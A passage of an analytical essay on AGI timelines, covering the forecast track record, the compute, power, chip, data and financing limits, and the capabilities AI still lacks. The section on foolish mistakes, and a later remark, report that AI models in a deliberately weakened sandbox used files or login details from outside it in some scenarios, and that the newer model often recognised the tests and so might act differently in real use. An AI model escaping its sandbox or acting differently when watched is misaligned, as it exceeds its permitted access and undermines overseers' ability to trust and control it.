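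The data also had problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions left after the removal of duplicates and other unsuitable entries. The median prediction put human-level AI 30 years away, and all six made before 1980 put it closer than that. The probability of this happening by chance is (½)⁶, or 1.6%, so the earliest public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. Public statements also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the predictions came from three groups, including a close circle of futurists from the 1990s.

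Even so, the median date in the original database was 2030, and it may be a coincidence that Metaculus forecasters now give the same year for their harder version of AGI.

### Recent forecasts of AI

More recent forecasts have often given dates that were too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and then estimated how long developers would take to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her main assumptions held up well, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were even more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*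 graded an earlier expert survey's forecasts for 32 AI milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored the previous 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The table gives some of his examples.

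| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
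| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

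Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement may later raise it from 10% to 20%, where he would have expected 12%.

Other scorekeepers have found the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August, and four had predicted too early a date. But the site tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Forecasts with early dates are also graded first, a problem that also affected the failed predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied.

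One of the four was Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he said he was wrong because hospitals did more scans when AI made reading them cheaper, and because he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. His error was mainly about jobs, and a forecaster can overestimate how quickly AI will affect employment even while underestimating how quickly its abilities will improve. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

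This record is much better evidence than vitalism or flight for how fast AI will improve over the next few years. It concerns the same technology, the forecasters gave numbers in advance, and Todd counted the accurate forecasts as well as the misses. However, it is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a single surprise, that the faster pace after 2024 continued, would make nearly all the benchmark forecasts too low at once. None of the questions in the table was about AGI itself, so the results need not change the view of someone like Erdil, who doubts that benchmarks show how close AGI is.

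Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Several groups have since moved their dates for advanced AI much closer. Anyone who moves these new dates forward again because earlier forecasts were too late is partly counting the same evidence twice.

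## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

People who forecast AGI within a few years usually assume that AI companies will keep getting more chips, electricity and money. The fullest check of that assumption is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's researchers examined whether that growth could continue until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

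They looked at four possible limits. For the physical resources, they estimated how much would be available in 2030, what share one company could put into a single training run, and how long the run might last. Each input was a range, so they ran the calculation on many random combinations of values from those ranges.

| Possible limit | Largest training run it would allow in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
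| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing, including memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to run short first, followed by chips. The margin is narrow, though, because the low ends of the first three ranges all fall below the target. They did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for it. A year later, Owen (2025) reached a similar view in *What will AI look like in 2030?* and judged that each obstacle could be overcome on current trends.

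Training compute has grown fast enough so far. Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth of 3.3 times a year from there would reach the target by mid-2030.

### Electricity

The power needed in 2030 can be worked out from a run whose details are public. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips, each needing about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would involve 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI's researchers expected chips to become 28% more efficient each year, which makes a factor of about 4 by 2030. They expected another factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of 3 from letting runs last longer. That gives

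27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts,

or 5.6 gigawatts, which they round up to 6.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Adding a fifth for cooling brings the total to about 1.2 gigawatts, so the 2030 run would need four or five such sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site could power the run by autumn 2028. At half that pace, one could do so by summer 2030.

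The power estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If training computation grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the run needs about 21 gigawatts. If it has to finish in 72 days, as Llama's did, it needs 17. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, it needs only 3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), quoted by Human Progress, projects that the largest machine will need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the power needs of the largest machines keep doubling every year.

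Even 9 gigawatts is less than 1% of US generating capacity. Getting that much power to one place is harder. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, the average wait to connect a new power station had reached five years, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Companies can avoid some of these delays by building their own gas or solar plants next to the data centre, which takes less than two years. Epoch AI calculated that power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, so a developer who could afford the chips could probably afford the electricity.

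A developer could also spread one training run over several sites. If the sites were on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each exchange of results would take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. If each update used 60 million word fragments, the model could learn from more than 10¹⁶ of them, far more than all the text on the web. The connections would need to carry much more data than most do now, but laying more fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

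Construction appears to be running late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total power by July 2026. In November, using the same rough allowance for cooling, two had passed 1 gigawatt and a third had nearly reached it. The other two were smaller, so they were at least several months late. These delays would not put 2030 out of reach.

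The United States as a whole would probably have enough power for such a run. Epoch AI's researchers expected US data centre capacity to grow about 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to about 90 in 2030. Other uses would take about 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If one company had a third of the 30 and put 80% of its share into a single training run, that run could draw about 8 gigawatts. But their estimates for such a run ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts, and political opposition to power stations, transmission lines or gas pipelines could keep the supply near the low end.

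### Chips and packaging

In 2024, the production of AI chips was limited by shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its stacks of memory. Silicon was not the constraint, since two million H100s, about as many as Nvidia was expected to ship that year, would take only 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that no company would get much more than a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be about 100 million. They expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each chip to become 44% faster, so new computing power would multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 each year.

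The actual figure has been near the upper end of that range. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, but sales started from a much lower level that year and buyers were rushing to get chips after ChatGPT came out. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only mean that buyers were waiting for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which the figures don't yet include.

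Nvidia is also no longer the only large supplier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, as many as Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024. The same page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so growth in FLOP alone understates the growth in how much work the chips can do.

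Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Leading companies can keep it going for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and notes that much of the world's AI computing power still belongs to others. If a company starts with 10% of the total and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises to 16%, 26%, 41% and 66%, and in the fifth year it would need more chips than exist. So training runs could keep growing faster than the chip supply until about 2030, but not for long afterwards unless chip production speeds up.

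### Memory

By 2024 manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. Much of the extra supply came from production lines that had made ordinary memory for phones and computers.

Manufacturers can convert each of those lines only once, and after that supply can grow only as fast as they build factories. In 2024 the leading manufacturer, SK Hynix, expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow by 60% a year, and an analyst firm expected production to grow by 45%, both well short of 2.5-fold. Developers can use less memory for each calculation, for example by storing numbers in 4 bits, but they have already begun to use that saving. If those forecasts hold, memory could slow the growth of computing power well before 2030.

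### Training data

Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion word fragments of distinct text, roughly 30 times as many as the largest known training set of 2024. By a common rule, a developer gets the most out of a training run with about 20 fragments for each parameter, so 500 trillion fragments suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it takes

6 × 2.5 × 10¹³ × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

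At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that size in about 2029, slightly before the 2030 target. The web is growing too slowly to change that date much.

Pictures and video could add to the training data. The researchers roughly guess that these hold about as much usable material as all the text, though nobody knows how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also train on the same text several times. The estimate for data runs from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which makes it by far the least certain of the four estimates.

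None of those estimates includes text written by AI models, which may matter most. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and train the next model on those that work. Epoch AI's researchers calculated that making good enough data this way might take as much computation as the training itself. That would double the computation needed, a delay of six months if computation grows fourfold a year. The method is much less certain for work that no program can check, and a model that learns too much from other models' mistakes can get worse.

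### Money

Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so the data centre for the 6-gigawatt run could cost up to $300 billion. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that rate, the data centre for the run would cost about $190 billion, more than any company has ever spent on one machine.

The largest buyers of AI hardware are close to spending as much as they earn. According to Fortune, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion the year before. That 1.8-fold increase is already smaller than the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues assume for spending on AI hardware. In June, Epoch AI found that these four companies and Oracle were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more than their operations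 brought in. In early 2026, investment in computing infrastructure made up 1.4% of US GDP, twice its earlier share, and three more doublings would take it above 11%.

In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, because the infrastructure for the chips can take years to finance and build. Demand has not been the problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic could not add servers fast enough, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Axios also noted that every new customer adds to the computing bill, so high demand doesn't guarantee a profit.

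Whether the spending can continue depends on how much revenue AI brings in. People around the world earn about $60 trillion a year from their work. AI that captured 1% of that would bring in $600 billion a year, enough to pay for several of these data centres. If revenue stalls well below that, spending will probably level off before shortages of power or chips limit it. Money could become the limit soonest, because investors can change their minds quickly, and transmission lines can only cause delays once someone wants to build them.

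### The estimate of less than 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders combined obstacles of this kind into a single probability. They define "transformative AGI" as an AI that can do nearly any human task, including physical ones, at no more than a human's cost, so an AGI that is superhuman but expensive would not qualify. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

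| Condition | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
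| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Of the conditions in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", the one on cost lowers the overall probability the most. The paper estimates that meeting it would take at least a 100,000-fold gain in cost efficiency. Computation per dollar has lately grown 49% a year, and at that rate the gain would take 29 years, too long to arrive by 2043. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, it would take less than eight years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a language model to a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even the slowest of these rates would give a 100,000-fold gain in just over five years, although they were measured on tasks AI can already do.

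Their figure also depends on how much computing a brain does. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum read them as allowing 1 to 10 million FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one H100 has about enough raw computing power to match a brain. At $30,000, used continuously for four years, it costs 86 cents an hour plus about 15 cents for electricity. Even if the program used only a tenth of each chip's computing power and so needed ten chips, it would cost about $10 an hour. The software would still have to be as good as the brain's, which is a separate condition in their list.

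The condition about chips and power is there because the AGI has to be "transformative". To replace human labour across the economy, manufacturers would have to make an enormous number of chips and robots. An AGI that does only mental work, and that only some people can afford to use, doesn't need robots or so many chips. Without the conditions about robots and about chips and power, the product rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

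Readers objected that you can multiply probabilities only if the conditions are independent, and these clearly aren't. A world where AI gets cheap is also one where companies rush to build more chips. As a point about arithmetic, the objection fails. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they knew the conditions were correlated and had estimated each chance on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. The rule

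P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

holds whether or not A and B are independent.

In practice, though, it is hard to raise the later numbers enough. Suppose there are five conditions, and we don't know whether the world is one where technology moves fast, so that each has a 90% chance, or slowly, so that each has a 30% chance. If both worlds are equally likely, each condition on its own has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The correct answer is

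½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%.

If the earlier conditions have been met, we are probably in the fast world, so the chance of meeting the fifth should be close to 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give their fifth condition only 46%, even after assuming that AI has already beaten people at learning and become 100,000 times cheaper. They say they would have given a much lower figure without those successes, but 46% still seems low given them.

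The forum critic had a better objection, that the list is "unnecessarily conjunctive". Doing very well on one condition can make up for missing another. For example, software far better than the brain's would make cheap chips less necessary. If you add five random quantities, the chance that the total is above average is about a half, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32. The critic later conceded that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for such trade-offs when they estimate costs, but not that they allow for them enough.

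The last five conditions together imply a 62% chance that something derails AGI. That might be reasonable if AGI would otherwise arrive in about 2042, after two decades in which wars and depressions could get in the way. If the technical steps were complete by 2030, there would be far less time for anything to go wrong.

### How long a slowdown would delay AGI

Nobody knows how much additional effective compute AGI needs, but the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use give a rough idea of how long a slowdown might delay it. The last row assumes that algorithms would also improve more slowly without new chips for experiments.

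| What happens to growth | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 11.25 times | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Spending levels off | 4.5 times | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Spending and computation per dollar level off | 3 times | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| They level off and algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year | 1.5 times | 17 | 34 |

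If AGI is a thousandfold increase away, running short of money would delay it by less than two years. The wait grows from years to decades only in the last row, which requires several trends to fail together. On present evidence, the supply of chips has slowed but not stopped. None of the limits on power, chips, memory, data or money would prevent AGI, because they restrict how fast developers can add resources, not the total they can eventually reach.

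Forecasts for 2027 hardly depend on these limits. A gigawatt site takes 1 to 3.6 years to build, so most of the computing power that developers will use in 2027 is already running or under construction. Forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s depend much more on whether investors will pay for sites that nobody has started building.

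## Whether the abilities AI still lacks are needed

More chips and electricity will bring AGI only if developers can turn them into the abilities that AI still lacks. Kokotajlo's two conditions help in judging each of these gaps. A missing ability is a reason to expect a long wait only if AGI needs it and researchers are unlikely to find it soon. Sceptics have named many abilities that AI lacked, and AI has since acquired some of them.

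### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that in November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which it got by running an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture is, roughly, that quantum computers have an enormous advantage over ordinary ones only on problems with special structure. After this proof, sceptics can no longer ask, as they could in late 2025, why language models, which have read most of what people have published, have never produced a correct new idea in any science.

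Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two open physics problems that the model solved. One concerns simplified universes in which black holes form as the temperature rises. Physicists had known since 1983 that the black holes form abruptly in large universes of this kind, but in 2003 they gave up on the calculation for very small ones because it was too laborious. Fable 5.2 finished the calculation, largely on its own, and found that black holes form abruptly there too.

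According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model also took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. Its longest software project lasted eight days and began when an engineer gave it an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it directed more than 1,000 subagents, AI programs that each do part of a job, as they wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and its own disk and network drivers.

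Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, gives a rough measure of the pace of progress. The best score was 8% in early 2025. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the leading models scored between 25% and 41% by that December. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though it could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

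### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Research seemed safer from automation than programming because a researcher has to judge what is worth trying. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems that had no solutions online. In each run, the tested model described experiments in words, and a second AI model, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. The tested model read the results and chose the next experiment until it had used 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same AI coder, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

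Each model's score measured how much chip time it saved. A model scored 2 if it needed 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

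The quality of the final results has risen more slowly. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up, so models have mostly become faster at reaching good results. Models also depend on clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the scores of two Claude models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' solutions, which weakens this as evidence against AI.

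TasteVal gave the models their problems, and models are worse at choosing problems for themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. The models' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the ones that resembled no human paper did worst, so the mismatch probably doesn't mean that the models had better ideas. The models tested include small, cheap ones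 such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best systems may do better.

### Learning from little data

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the strongest case that something basic is missing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he suggests defining intelligence as sample efficiency, meaning how little data someone needs to work fluently in a new field. He doubts that AI has improved much by this measure in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given their models more and better data.

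He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes by the age of 18 to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments. The gap with human learners is about 50,000-fold at 10 trillion fragments and about a million-fold at 200 trillion. It persists after initial training. Patel points out that developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, such as converting old documents into polished Word files. By contrast, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

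One objection he answers is that evolution gave people a head start. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model. It more likely supplied good rules for learning. Another objection is that people also learn from everything they see and touch, but blind and deaf people miss much of that information and are just as intelligent.

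The most technical objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, so a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might catch up. Patel tests this with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, in which a model's error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. The experiments gave α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. If a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α ≈ 0.82 times the data term, and the two add up to 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would need less data by a factor of

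1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5,

or roughly ten, as Patel says. A gap of 50,000 would still be about 6,000. This is a good argument against closing the gap with bigger models alone, but the formula describes one way of training, and a better way could have different constants.

Learning by trial and error is even less efficient on long tasks. A model may find out only at the end whether it succeeded, and a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that a model learning from the longest chains of reasoning may gain less than one bit for every 10,000 word fragments it writes.

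Patel himself doesn't think AI needs to learn as efficiently as humans to do most office work. Training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would be absurd, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of conversations.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI has trouble with work that nobody can practise thousands of times. It calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it at once in identical simulations. Programming is grindable, but winning a court case or an election is not, because the result takes months and nobody can replay the case with one argument changed. An AGI that does the full range of mental work would have to do these jobs too, so it would need to learn from little data unless skills from grindable tasks carry over.

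AI companies are betting that they do carry over, and TasteVal is some evidence that the companies are right. The problems were new, each run had time for only a limited number of experiments, and Opus 5.5 still needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. So within a single session, a model can already learn quickly from a few results. But these models have read a great deal about AI research, and less about running a particular election campaign.

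It is harder to say whether researchers will soon find a more efficient way to train models. According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve the problem. The TasteVal results suggest that AI could help a lot if the solution is a clever combination of known methods, but there is less evidence that AI can supply a truly new idea if one is needed.

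### Learning on the job

A model's knowledge is in its parameters, which developers stop changing before they release it. They can't simply keep training it after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids this partly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually.

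Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has studied many cases but has never done an internship. AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for customers. The models learn nothing from this work, though they could learn from it how organisations really operate and what mistakes the models themselves tend to make.

He also gives the best reply to his own argument. A model can use anything in its context window, the text it has in front of it, without changing its parameters. New employees often take six months to become useful. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days is

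2,000 × 8 × 125 = 2 million words.

Some models can already take in nearly that much at once. Patel doubts that this will be enough, because models do worse with very long contexts and because compressing experience seems to help people generalise from it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi is less sceptical on many of these points.

Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who think AI needs a new design that combines learning by watching with learning by doing and uses a third system to switch between them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, considers language models only about a quarter of intelligence but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and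 Khurram Javed*.

One optimist, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reports. In October, Sutton and Javed were still presenting it as the problem their new company would solve, so Douglas probably expected it too soon.

### Foolish mistakes

Small error rates matter a great deal in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The model will finish

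0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of its jobs. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and it finishes 90%. This is how a thousand fallible subagents could build a working operating system, since some of them tested and reviewed what the others wrote.

Models are still unreliable at ordinary office procedures. Hindustan Times reports that the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, a mistake that a good scientist would avoid. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

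Some kinds of error have become much rarer. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer they were supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But the newer model more often identified the scenarios as possible tests, so it might behave differently in real use.

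AGI needs to be about as reliable as the people who do the same work. Requiring it to make no silly mistakes would be a much higher standard, which most people would fail. Nothing in these results points to a barrier that would keep AI below human reliability for long.

### Physical work

Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and Hindustan Times reports that it is skilled at tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

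That is fast progress, but a simulated robot is the kind of thing Patel calls grindable, because a developer can run the same simulation thousands of times. Real kitchens all differ, and mistakes such as dropping a plate can't be undone. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the machinery is already good enough for a lot of useful work. But robots can't learn that quickly. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots still can't do complex, open-ended jobs.

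If AGI includes physical work, Dettmers's claim that physical-world data is too expensive therefore still holds, at least until robots do as well in real homes as in simulations.

### How the definition settles the matter

A system could do an accountant's job as well as the average accountant, yet occasionally pay the same invoice twice for no sensible reason and be unable to fix a tap or help a patient out of bed. Whether it would count as AGI depends entirely on the standard used.

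| Standard for AGI | What today's systems still lack |
|---|---|
| The median human on most mental tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Perhaps only reliability at routine office work and skills that take months to learn on the job |
| A well-educated adult on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | At least the ability to store new long-term memories |
| A competent human who makes no silly errors (Dettmers in 2020) | Near-perfect reliability |
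| Physical work as well as mental work (Dettmers in 2025) | Robots that can do unfamiliar jobs in real places |

The case for a long wait is stronger for the standards further down the table. Two people could agree about every measurement in this field while one expects AGI in 2028 by the first standard and the other expects it after 2050 by the last.

### Sceptical predictions and results

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on tests whose contents were absent from their training data, and this prediction has turned out to be wrong. Unsolved problems are the best test of it, because nobody has written down the answers, and AI has now solved many of them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a "logic system", which they always thought machines could handle, but that reply doesn't cover the TasteVal problems, which were also new and whose results even experts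 can't work out in advance.

The claim by van Rooij and colleagues that AI's apparent successes collapse under rigorous testing has failed, at least in mathematics. A computer checked every line of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about as rigorous as a test can be, and the proof passed. This result doesn't affect van Rooij and colleagues' own theorem, which is about AI behaving as people do. Dettmers's 2020 forecast of little further improvement had proved wrong by 2025.

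Other sceptics made no prediction that these results could contradict. Searle and Seth write about understanding and consciousness, not about which jobs a machine can do. Penrose's argument allows a computer to find any proof by searching. But if human insight gave mathematicians the advantage he describes, it is odd that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics.

Roli and colleagues come closer to making a prediction, since they think algorithms can't find new uses for things. A model that completes a task with login details it found outside its sandbox has done something very similar to finding a new use, though they could again answer that the use was already implicit in its training.

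Some predictions are still open. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". This will be hard to check because developers now combine scaling with a great deal of training by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted more specifically that increasing the scale of models another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he meant training computation, which has been growing about fivefold a year, the hundredfold increase will be complete in about autumn 2028.

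Patel has offered to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He expects this because much of their work is very different from anything in the training data and because AI will make them more productive. Programming is the job where AI has the most data and can practice most easily, so if he loses, the abilities AI lacks will be a weaker reason to expect that automating other office jobs will take a long time.
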